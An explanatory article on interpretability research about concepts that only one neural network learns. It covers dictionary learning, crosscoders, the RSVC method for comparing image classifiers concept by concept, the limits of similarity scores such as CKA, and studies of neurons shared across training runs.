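# Long-tailed concepts: important features that only one neural network learns

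## What it means for a concept to be unique to one network

Two neural networks trained for the same task usually rely on mostly the same internal patterns, but each tends to have some that nobody can reconstruct from the other's internal state. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, call such a pattern unique to its network, or model-exclusive.

A pattern that a new model has and an older, trusted model lacks is a sensible first place to look for behaviour that no existing test covers. Anthropic's research summary *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares searching for such patterns to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole million-line program. Unique patterns also bear on the scientific question of whether training on a given task leads to roughly one solution or any of several.

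### Activations and concepts

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of neurons, which each produce one number, and the numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. BERT base, an early language model, has 12 layers of 768 neurons. If a researcher runs 10,000 sentences through it and keeps one set of activations per sentence from one layer, the result is a table of 10,000 rows and 768 columns.

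Comparisons between networks start from such tables. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey the methods in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. They note that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can also give similar outputs from quite dissimilar activations.

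A single column of the table is hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concepts. A concept is a direction or pattern in a layer's activations that responds to a recognisable group of inputs, and a direction is a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. The *LENS Project*, a website that catalogues the concepts of an image classifier called ResNet-50, lists black coffee, foam, latte art and a handle among the concepts behind the label "espresso", though nobody chose these in advance. The site marks the handle as a bias, which is reasonable since teacups have handles too.

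### Dictionary learning

The usual way to extract concepts is dictionary learning, which approximates the table of activations as the product of two other tables:

A ≈ UW

Here A holds the activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of d neurons. W is the dictionary, and each of its k rows is one concept direction. U is an n by k matrix whose entries, the concept coefficients, measure how strongly each concept is present in each input. If a photograph has a coefficient of 3 for foam and 1 for handle, its activations are roughly three times the foam direction plus the handle direction. Researchers find out what a concept responds to by looking at the inputs with the largest coefficients in its column of U.

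*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several seemingly unrelated extraction methods solve the same problem. Each method chooses U and W to minimize the squared error ‖A − UW‖², and the methods differ only in the constraints they add.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) also requires that no entry of U or W be negative. Concepts can then add to one another but not cancel, which favours parts of things, such as an ear or a patch of sky. The constraint makes the reconstruction slightly less accurate. On ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues found a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 for NMF, against 0.54 for principal component analysis, a classical method that allows negative values. But when they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, the NMF concepts changed much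 less (0.14 against 0.38 on their instability score). The instability score matters more in a search for unique concepts, because a concept that depends on which images were used is weak evidence about the network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies a small neural network to the same equation. Its first half computes the coefficients from the activations and sets all but a few of them to zero, and its second half is the dictionary. The dictionary usually has far more entries, called latents, than the layer has neurons. This is because networks seem to represent more concepts in a layer than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

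*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It computes one set of coefficients U from both models' activations, A₁ and A₂, but gives each latent a separate output direction for each model, so that A₁ ≈ UW₁ and A₂ ≈ UW₂. If a latent's direction for the second model is close to zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to that model's reconstruction, and researchers count it as exclusive to the first. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from. Out of a million latents, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and most of those had no obvious meaning. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) likewise found that exclusive latents tend to respond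 to many inputs and mix several meanings.

### Similarity and importance

Whether the other network has a concept and whether the concept does anything are separate matters, and they call for separate measurements.

Concept similarity measures how well a concept from one network, the target model, can be predicted from the activations of a second network, the predicting model. A regression estimates the concept's coefficients from the second network's activations on the same inputs. The similarity is the correlation between the estimated and true coefficients on inputs held back from the fitting. It is near 1 if the predicting model carries the same information, and near 0 if it carries none in a form that the regression can use. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) bases its comparison of image classifiers on this score.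 The regression uses the whole layer because matching one dictionary against the other can miss features that the networks share. For example, one dictionary may hold a single concept for a dog's ears and snout together, while the other has a separate concept for each. Neither separate concept would match the combined one very well, even though both networks encode the same features.

A concept's importance is how much it contributes to the target model's output. In the *LENS Project*'s scoring, a concept with 30% importance supplies 30% of the summed scores behind the network's prediction of a given class.

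A concept can be important to a network even if it shows up only weakly in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A small network learned to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input, one simple and one complicated. It got both right on unseen data, and its final step used both in the same way. Yet the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%.

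A concept's similarity and importance can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. When both are high, both networks have the concept and the target model relies on it. When similarity is high and importance is low, both networks represent the concept but the target model barely uses it, as might happen with the sky behind a bird. When both are low, only the target model has the concept, and it hardly affects the model's answers. When similarity is low and importance is high, only the target model has the concept, and its answers depend on it. Kondapaneni and colleagues found an example in a vision transformer (a classifier of a newer design than ResNet-50), which had a concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries. ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce the concept, and replacing it with ResNet-50's poor estimates noticeably changed the transformer's output.

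A concept is unique if it has low similarity, whatever its importance. A unique concept therefore may or may not explain a difference in behaviour.

### Why a single similarity score cannot name the difference

Many comparisons of networks skip concepts altogether and reduce two tables of activations to one number. A widely used example is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far two networks agree on which inputs resemble which. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as a score from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect alignment. If A and B are the activations of the two networks on the same inputs, after subtraction of each neuron's mean, then in its linear form

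CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up contributions from every pairing of a neuron in one network with a neuron in the other. Nobody can work back from that total to the concept that lowered it. A score of 0.9 could come from one missing concept or from a slight mismatch in all of them.

CKA also gives little weight to weakly represented concepts. Suppose a layer has uncorrelated directions, one carrying 50% of the variance and another 5%, as in the example from Lampinen and colleagues. Suppose a second layer is identical but lacks the 5% direction. CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so the CKA between the two layers is still above 0.99, even if half of what the first network does depends on the missing direction.

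Something like this happens in real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those of least variance. They had to delete 97% of them before CKA showed a bigger change than the usual difference between two BERTs trained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a training run's random choices). By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier using that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a CKA threshold of 99% for ResNet-18, an image classifier.

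Some single-number measures are more sensitive. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, detected a difference at about 85% in the BERT test. A more sensitive score detects a difference sooner, but it still doesn't identify what differs.

### The long tail

Scoring each concept separately gives a distribution of similarity scores instead of a single number. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of image classifiers and found that most concepts scored above about 0.6, with fewer and fewer concepts at scores closer to zero. The "long tail" is this low end of the distribution, and it was longer in ResNets than in vision transformers.

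In machine learning, "long-tailed" also commonly describes categories with few examples in a dataset, such as rare species in a collection of wildlife photographs. Here it refers to the tail of the similarity distribution, and a concept in that tail can respond to ordinary images.

Most concepts in the tail have little effect on the output. In the ResNets especially, the target model hardly used most of the concepts that the other network failed to predict. A few exceptions combine low similarity with high importance, and they turned up clearly in three of the four pairs. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between networks to the combined effect of many concepts of moderate similarity and importance, rather than to these exceptions. The exceptions are still worth studying because each one is a specific, nameable candidate for something that one network does and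 the other does not.

### Four explanations for an apparently unique concept

A concept that looks unique may do so for any of these reasons:

- (a) Measurement error: the other network has the concept, and the method missed it.
- (b) An accident of one training run: the same recipe with another random seed would not have produced the concept.
- (c) An effect of different training data, training objective or architecture.
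- (d) A different computation: the two networks do the same task by different steps, and the concept belongs to the steps of only one.

Measurement error is a serious possibility. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, stress that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes to a sparse autoencoder's size, sparsity or starting weights can yield very different concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that with NMF, raising the number of concepts per class disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many falsely exclusive crosscoder latents to the penalty used in training. Measurement error can also hide real differences. A standard crosscoder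 has to reconstruct both models with one set of latents, which favours shared latents, as Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation" and so records a match where there is none.

To measure how much chance in training affects a network's concepts, researchers change only the random seed. Kondapaneni and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained vision transformer twice on bird photographs, using two seeds. The average concept similarity between the two copies was 0.89, compared with 0.80 between transformers with different pretraining. The seed does not account for the whole gap between 0.89 and 1, because even a network's own activations do not predict its concepts perfectly.

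The comparison of 0.89 with 0.80 suggests causes in the training recipe. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that earlier work attributes the resemblance between networks to shared data, scale and objectives, so networks that share less of these should diverge more. Some differences are easy to explain. A classifier trained on birds and cars had a concept for the racing stripe of a Shelby Mustang, which a classifier trained only on birds could not reproduce. It is harder to explain a latent that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in Qwen3-8B, a language model developed in China. The latent controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lacks it. Anthropic's summary says that the method "does not determine" the origin of such features, which could be a deliberate choice by the developer or an unintended product of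 the data.

Lampinen and colleagues point to a simple function that networks can compute in different ways, exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network might compute "at least one" and "both", and subtract the second from the first. Another might compute "first without second" and "second without first", and add them. Their outputs are identical, but the second network's intermediate values are the same when both inputs are true as when neither is, so they cannot fully reproduce the first network's "both". If the four possible inputs are equally common, the best prediction of "both" from those values correlates with its true value at only about 0.58. The concept "both" would then score low on similarity, although the first network needs it to compute its output.

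This example also shows why the four explanations can overlap. Accidents of training and differences in recipe explain where a concept came from, while a different computation explains what the concept does. Two networks with the same data and architecture could learn different versions of exclusive-or purely because of their seeds, in which case (b) and (d) would both be true. Or a difference in architecture could make one version easier to learn, in which case (c) and (d) would both be true.

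## Comparing trained image classifiers concept by concept

Kondapaneni and colleagues compare two image classifiers with a method they call RSVC, an abbreviation of their paper's title. The classifiers can differ in size, architecture or training, because RSVC uses only the activations that both produce for the same images.

### From photographs to concepts

RSVC works on one class at a time. For the class "barbell", it starts with photographs that the target model labels as barbells, whether or not the label is right. This rule comes from CRAFT, an earlier method for extracting concepts. Fel, Picard and colleagues explain in *CRAFT* (2022) that the aim is to understand the model rather than the people who labelled the data, and that keeping only correctly classified images could hide biases and failures. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon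 "shovel". The two most influential concepts behind that label were dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

A photograph usually contains several things, but a small patch of it is more likely to show just one, such as a hand or a weight plate. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore cut each photograph into 16 evenly spaced square patches and enlarge every patch to the network's input size. The networks can handle patches because their training included cropped images. A class with 100 photographs gives 1,600 patches.

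The next step is to run the patches through the network and record the activations of the last layer before the output. Dictionary learning then splits these activations into ten concepts per class. ImageNet, the standard dataset for such classifiers, has 1,000 classes, so this gives 10,000 concepts per network. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found concepts that looked like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

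Kondapaneni and colleagues use NMF for ResNets. For vision transformers, they use a variant called semi-NMF, because these models' activations include negative numbers, which NMF cannot reproduce. Semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the concept directions but still requires every coefficient to be zero or more.

The two networks will not label exactly the same photographs as barbells, so their concepts come from somewhat different sets of images. To compare the concepts, RSVC pools the two sets and runs all the patches through both networks. It keeps each network's dictionary W fixed and recomputes the coefficients by finding the non-negative U that minimizes ‖A − UW‖². Each concept then has a column of coefficients, one for every patch in the pooled set.

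### Predicting a concept from the other network

Call the target model 1 and the predicting model 2. RSVC fits a linear regression from model 2's raw activations, A₂, to model 1's concept coefficients, U₁. It looks for the table of weights B that minimizes

(1/n) Σ (A₂B − U₁)² + λ‖B‖₁

where n is the number of patches and ‖B‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, so that each prediction uses only a few of model 2's neurons. Statisticians call a regression with this penalty a lasso. Kondapaneni and colleagues set λ to 0.1 after trying several values on part of the data.

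The penalty matters because a regression may have as few as 80 patches to learn from (the maximum is 3,200), while ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons in the layer before its output. Without the penalty, the regression could fit the 80 patches perfectly by chance and then fail on new ones. As a further precaution, Kondapaneni and colleagues fit five regressions on different parts of the data, average their weights, and test the result on photographs from the dataset's validation or test split.

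The correlation behind the similarity score is Pearson's, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. Here is an invented example with six patches:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True coefficient | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good prediction | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Poor prediction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The calculation starts by subtracting each row's mean from its entries. The correlation is then the sum of the patch-by-patch products of the two rows, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares. This gives 21.33 / √(25.33 × 19.33) ≈ 0.96 for the good prediction and 3 / √(25.33 × 4) ≈ 0.30 for the poor one. A researcher would conclude from the good prediction that model 2 has the concept in some form, and from the poor one that the concept might be unique to model 1.

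RSVC also runs the regression in the other direction, from model 1's activations to model 2's concepts. The two results can differ because one network may contain all of the other's concepts as well as some that the other lacks.

A low score between networks is informative only if a high score was possible, so RSVC also predicts each network's concepts from that network's own activations. These same-model scores are much higher than the scores between networks, so the regression generally works. But Kondapaneni and colleagues found that some vision transformers have important concepts that are hard to predict even from their own activations. A score of 0.3 between networks is much stronger evidence of a difference if the same-model score is 0.9 than if it is 0.4.

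### Why regression is better than matching

Comparing the networks takes less computation if their concepts are matched directly. For each concept of the target model, this means calculating its correlation with each of the other model's ten concepts for that class and keeping the highest value.

This goes wrong when the two dictionaries divide the same information differently, as with the dog's ears and snout, which are one concept in one network and two in the other. Suppose the combined concept's coefficient is the sum of the two separate ones, which are independent and have equal variance. Its correlation with each of them is then only 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, but a regression that uses both can predict it exactly and score 1.

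Matching also misses anything that the other network's dictionary leaves out. Ten concepts don't capture everything in a layer, so the activations may contain information that none of the ten represents. For both reasons, Kondapaneni and colleagues describe the matching score as a noisy lower bound on similarity. When they calculated both scores on the same images, regression gave the higher value for most but not all concepts.

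Later work with sparse autoencoders supports the distinction. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) separates translation, where one network's activations can be reconstructed from the other's, from concept consistency, where the concepts themselves match one to one. In experiments with autoencoders trained on three image models, neither property reliably led to the other. Autoencoders trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation but only 0.22 on consistency. Those trained for consistency scored 0.60 on consistency but 0.14 on translation, no better than autoencoders trained without alignment. So even if two concept dictionaries don't match, one network may still contain the other's information. RSVC's regression is closer to a test of translation, which is the right property for checking whether the other network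 has the information at all.

Matching is still useful for quickly surveying many layers. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, it covered all 833 pairs of layers in about four hours, while regression took two and a half hours for a single pair. In all the comparisons, concept similarity was highest in the early layers, declined with depth, and rose slightly towards the end. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that networks organize information more similarly as they approach the output. Unique concepts would then be relatively hard to find in the last layer.

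Regression can overstate how similar two models are, because it can approximate a concept by combining parts that the predicting model never combines. For example, ResNet-50 has a concept for volleyball players in active positions, with an emphasis on hands and arms near the net. The regression approximated it with ResNet-18 neurons that respond to balls in the air, players near nets and close-ups of nets. The approximation was poor, but even a high score would have shown only that ResNet-18 has the parts of the concept, not that it uses them together.

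### Measuring importance

RSVC scores importance with concept integrated gradients, a technique that Fel and colleagues adapted from an older one for scoring parts of the input.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the original version, which applies to pixels and other inputs. The method gradually changes a baseline input, such as a completely black image, into the real one. At each step, it calculates the gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the network's output changes as that pixel changes. A pixel's importance is its average gradient across these steps, multiplied by the total change in the pixel. These values add up to the difference between the network's output for the real image and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

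The concept version replaces pixels with concept coefficients, and its baseline is an input in which every coefficient is zero. If s(u) is the network's score for a class when the coefficients are u, then

importance of concept i = uᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂s(αu)/∂uᵢ dα

where α rises from 0 (no concepts) to 1 (the real coefficients). Kondapaneni and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 steps, and end up with one importance value for each concept in each class.

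In the last layer before the output, the formula becomes very simple. The output layer is linear, meaning that it multiplies the activations by a fixed list of weights v and adds a constant b. Since the activations are approximately uW, the class score is

s(u) = uWv + b = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + b

where wᵢ is the i-th entry of Wv, and measures how far concept i's direction pushes the class score up or down. The gradient with respect to uᵢ is wᵢ at every step, so the average is also wᵢ, and the importance of the concept is uᵢwᵢ. In other words, it is the coefficient times its weight.

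The photograph from earlier has a coefficient of 3 for foam and 1 for handle. If their weights for "espresso" are 2 and 1.5, and the constant is 0.5, foam contributes 6 and the handle 1.5. This raises the score from 0.5 to 8, with foam supplying 80% of the rise. Setting the foam coefficient to zero would lower the score by 6. Fel and colleagues proved that in this layer, removing concepts in the order given by integrated gradients lowers the class score as fast as any order can.

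This precision applies only to the reconstruction UW. Anything the ten concepts don't capture gets no importance, even if the network uses it. Kondapaneni and colleagues note that the reconstruction error varies between networks, and that this may explain some of their results.

### The four comparisons

Kondapaneni and colleagues took six networks from timm, a public library of trained image models, and compared them in four pairs. ViT-S and ViT-L are a small and a large vision transformer. DINO and MAE are vision transformers of the same size that learned from images without labels. DINO learned to give matching outputs for different views of the same image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The researchers then fine-tuned both on NABirds, a collection of labelled bird photographs.

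| Pair | Test dataset | Accuracy | Main known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 70.6% and 79.8% | Size |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | ImageNet | 81.3% and 85.8% | Size |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | ImageNet | 79.8% and 81.3% | Architecture and pretraining data |
| DINO and MAE | NABirds | 71.2% and 71.2% | Pretraining method |

In the pairs where the networks differ in size, they also differ clearly in accuracy, so one would expect their concepts to differ too. The networks in the other two pairs are about equally accurate, so comparing them tests whether such networks can still rely on different concepts.

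For each pair, Kondapaneni and colleagues plotted every concept by its similarity and importance. The plots show a long tail, mostly at low importance, that is longer for the ResNets than for the vision transformers. This difference may not come from architecture, since the study also used a different version of NMF for each family.

DINO and MAE are the only pair without clear cases of concepts with low similarity and high importance. It is hard to pick out one reason, because this pair differs from the others in its dataset and pretraining as well as in having identical architectures. A shared basic design doesn't rule out such concepts, since ViT-S and ViT-L have them.

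Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that concepts of medium similarity and medium importance outweigh the unique ones, and a rough calculation shows how this could happen. A prediction with correlation r accounts for at most r² of the variance in the true coefficients. If ten concepts contribute equally to a class score, and nine have a similarity of 0.7 while one has a similarity of 0.2, the unexplained part is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 for each of the nine and 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 for the other. If the errors are independent, the nine together contribute 4.6 units of error, which is most of the total, although the nearly unique concept has the largest single error at about 1.

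The plots mark regions such as "low similarity, high importance", but the paper does not count the concepts in them or set a cut-off below which a concept counts as unique. The results therefore show that important unique concepts exist, at least by this measure, but not whether they make up 1% of a network's concepts or 0.01%. Anyone could produce a count for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 using the code that Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) released as *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC)*. That comparison took them about 20 hours on a computer with one graphics card. The repository lists the remaining comparisons as still to be added.

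### Looking at the images behind a low score

Once a concept has a low score, the next step is to find out what the other network is missing. Looking only at the images with the largest coefficients can be misleading, because the true and predicted coefficients may be highest for the same few images and still be unrelated across the rest. Regression makes this more likely because it minimizes squared error. A large miss on an image with a high coefficient adds far more to the total than many small misses elsewhere, so the regression fits the top images first.

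In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained a small network to recognize handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, and compared an early version of it (94% accuracy) with the final one (98%). They used NMF to extract three concepts from each version and displayed the images with the largest coefficients for each concept. These images looked practically indistinguishable between the two versions. The versions differed in the smaller coefficients, for digits that the early version was less sure about, and the displays leave those digits out.

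RSVC gets around this by showing three groups of images for each concept:

- the images with the largest true coefficients, which show what the concept responds to
- the most under-predicted images, where the true coefficient is furthest above the prediction
- the most over-predicted images, where the prediction is furthest above the true coefficient.

For the poor prediction in the invented example, patch 1 is the most under-predicted (actual value 5, predicted 2) and patch 3 is the most over-predicted (actual value 0, predicted 3). To keep the groups varied, RSVC takes only one patch from each photograph, and it leaves the concept's top ten images out of the other two groups.

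ResNet-50 has a concept whose top images show hands and arms lifting a barbell. When Kondapaneni and colleagues used regression to predict this concept from ViT-S, the predictions were too low for images of hands, people and squat racks, and too high for images that focus on weight plates. They infer that ViT-S has no specific concept of hands lifting a barbell, and that the regression relied on gym equipment in general instead. They also gave the top images and the over-predicted images to ChatGPT-4o, which described the first group as people exercising and the second as mainly equipment.

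ChatGPT-4o's answer supports their description of the images but is not independent evidence about ViT-S. Many of the top images include the upright supports of a squat rack, and the under-predicted images include racks too, so the concept could be closer to "someone lifting at a rack" than to its given name, "hands lifting a barbell".

**Strawberry.** The target model, ViT-S, has a mixed-fruit concept that the regression could not reproduce from ResNet-50's activations. According to ChatGPT-4o, the images where the regression over-predicts the concept show only strawberries, while the concept's top images also contain grapes, blueberries and kiwi. So the regression seems to have found strawberries in ResNet-50's activations but not the mixture. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 ignores mixed fruit entirely, which goes further than the evidence. The regression only tests whether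 a weighted sum of neurons in one layer can reproduce the concept, so ResNet-50 could represent mixed fruit in an earlier layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Because the concept comes from a vision transformer, its same-model score would also be worth checking first.

DINO has a concept for the tail of a blue jay. The predictions from MAE were too low for images of tails and too high for a seemingly random selection of other images, which suggests that MAE does not represent the tail separately from the rest of the bird. ChatGPT-4o described the top images a little differently, as close-ups of the blue and black patterns on wings and tails, and ten or so images may not be enough to decide whether the concept is the tail or the feather pattern. Kondapaneni and colleagues call the tail an important feature for DINO, but it is a weaker example of a long-tailed concept than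 the strawberry concept, partly because it comes from the one pair of models whose plot did not show important concepts with low similarity.

In all three cases, a person has to guess what a concept means from a few images and then guess what the other network lacks. *Representational Difference Explanations* also criticizes RSVC for extracting concepts from each network separately, because the resulting concepts partly overlap and are hard to compare. For each image, the paper's alternative, RDX, ranks all the others by how close they are in each network's activations. It then looks for groups of images that are close together in one network and far apart in the other, and displays them directly.

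On photographs of primates, RDX found that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, has separate groups for tan-coloured gibbons and gibbons with white fur on their chins, while DINO mixes them. These groups are easier to interpret than a list of over-predicted and under-predicted images, but they don't measure importance. In a comparison on maple trees, only some of the groups corresponded to differences in classification.

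### Cause and origin

Neither similarity nor importance shows that a concept causes two networks to behave differently. Importance measures only the concept's share of the target model's score for a class, and the predicting model may reach the same score from other evidence. ViT-S is slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 across ImageNet, even though it seems to lack the barbell concept. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that a model that lacks a concept may not perform worse on the class, because there are many correct ways to recognize an object. To connect a concept to the output, they use a replacement test, which swaps the concept's true coefficients for the predicted ones and measures how the target model's outputs change.

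The comparisons also cannot show what caused a difference. ResNet-50 and ViT-S differ in both architecture and training data. Their names in the timm library show that ResNet-50 trained only on the standard ImageNet, while ViT-S first trained on a larger version with about 21,000 categories. ViT-S might have its mixed-fruit concept because it is a transformer, or because the larger dataset has more categories of food. ResNet-50's barbell concept is harder to explain by data, since that model trained on less, but the training procedures also differed.

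The ResNet-50 may also have learned the barbell concept by chance. The library supplied only one copy of each of the six networks, so we can't tell whether a second ResNet-50 would learn it too. The two runs on bird photographs used different seeds but started from the same pretrained DINO, so they varied only the last stage of training. To find out whether a concept belongs to an architecture, a dataset or a single run, researchers would need several copies of each network that differ in only one of these at a time.

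## How many features have a counterpart in another network

Researchers were counting shared features about ten years before RSVC, starting with single neurons. Neurons are easy to compare because each one is already a column in the table of activations and doesn't have to be extracted.

### Matching neurons one to one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet. The classifier was based on AlexNet, an influential design from 2012, and the copies differed only in their random starting weights. All four ended up between 58.6% and 58.9% accurate.

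The first five layers of these networks, conv1 to conv5, are convolutional, so each neuron responds to one small pattern wherever it occurs in the image. Li and colleagues paired each neuron in one copy with the neuron in the same layer of another copy that correlated with it most strongly across ImageNet's validation images. In conv1, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. The share of neurons with no match above 0.5 was 17% in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. When they used mutual information instead of correlation, which detects non-linear relationships as well as linear ones, seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 stayed the same.

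Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, and that each also has some rare features the other lacks. "Rare" means that few training runs produce the feature. However, these percentages come from a single pair of copies, and a neuron with no match in the second copy might have one in a third, so they can't show how rare any particular feature is.

### Recoded or missing

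A neuron, like a concept, can lack a match in another network even when both networks have the same information. Li and colleagues imagine one network that represents human faces with six neurons and another that uses five, so one of the six has no match.

To look for cases like this, they used lasso regression to predict each neuron in one copy from a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, as RSVC later did for concepts. On average, 4.7 neurons were enough to predict a neuron in conv1, and 2.5 were enough in conv2. For many of the unmatched neurons in these layers, the other network therefore seems to hold the same information, spread over a small group of neurons.

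The evidence for this is better in conv1 than in conv2. With the heaviest penalty, which should leave almost no weights, the regression's error was about 0.5 in every layer, so that is roughly the error of a useless prediction. The best setting cut the error to 0.16 in conv1 but only to 0.34 in conv2. These figures average over all neurons, so they don't show how well the regression did on the unmatched ones.

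In conv3 to conv5, the lowest errors were between 0.38 and 0.44, and Li and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. The features there might really differ between the copies, or the fitting might have gone wrong. In conv4, a light penalty lowered the error from 0.48 to 0.42, which is some evidence of a fitting problem. With only 384 neurons and thousands of images to learn from, a penalty shouldn't help that much unless the fitting stopped too early. So although 92% of conv4 neurons had no partner, the share of features that are actually missing could be much lower.

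Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give another reason to expect recoding. They trained image classifiers from different starting weights and paired up neurons between networks as well as possible. Making the networks 32 times wider hardly changed the average match. In all but the narrowest networks, the match was lower than between two untrained networks.

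The choice of neurons matters to some extent. When Brown and colleagues replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them and retrained the later layers, accuracy fell considerably. But more than one set of neurons works well, so two equally good networks can easily learn different sets.

### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did a similar count for GPT-2, an early family of language models. They ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through each of five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random seeds. For every neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron, in any layer, of each of the other four.

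With 98,304 candidates in each copy, some correlations will be high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, which they obtained by randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copy:

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (highest correlation with a real neuron − highest correlation with a mixed neuron)

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

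This test is stricter than the one Li and colleagues used. A neuron with a highest correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.3 would count as matched in the AlexNet study, but its excess correlation is only 0.4. Subtracting the baseline also lowers the score for features that a layer spreads over many neurons, because a random mixture of neurons can then correlate with them about as well as a single neuron can. The 1.3% is therefore the proportion of neurons that are shared, and the proportion of features could be far higher. Gurnee and colleagues take the result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most network behaviour.

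A neuron that lacks a close match in one of the four other copies usually lacks one in all of them, which the AlexNet study did not show. For a typical neuron, the highest correlation with any neuron in another copy differed by only 0.049 between the copy with the best match and the copy with the worst.

Most of the universal neurons are easy to interpret. The most common type responds to a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to the token after a comma, to medical text or to a position in the input. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.

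### One dictionary for three models

Later surveys compare dictionary entries instead of neurons. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on three image models at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with text) and a vision transformer (ViT) that learned from ImageNet's labels.

Unlike a crosscoder, a universal sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients from one model at a time, and then has to reconstruct all of the models from them. Each training step picks a model i at random and turns its activations into coefficients Uᵢ, with only a few of the 6,144 latents active. The loss to minimize is

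loss = ‖A₁ − UᵢW₁‖ + ‖A₂ − UᵢW₂‖ + ‖A₃ − UᵢW₃‖

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the three models' activations for the same images, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are their dictionaries. If the step picks SigLIP, for example, the coefficient for "dog face" comes from SigLIP's activations but must also help to reconstruct DINOv2's. That works only if the latent stands for much the same thing in both models.

Thasarathan and colleagues count a latent as firing for a model when its coefficient for an image patch is above a threshold. Their first measure, firing entropy, is 1 if a latent fires equally often for all three models and 0 if it fires for only one. More than 1,000 latents scored close to 1, another cluster scored around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2. A latent that fires equally often for two models and never for the third would score log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63, so the cluster around 0.6 is consistent with concepts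 that two of the models share.

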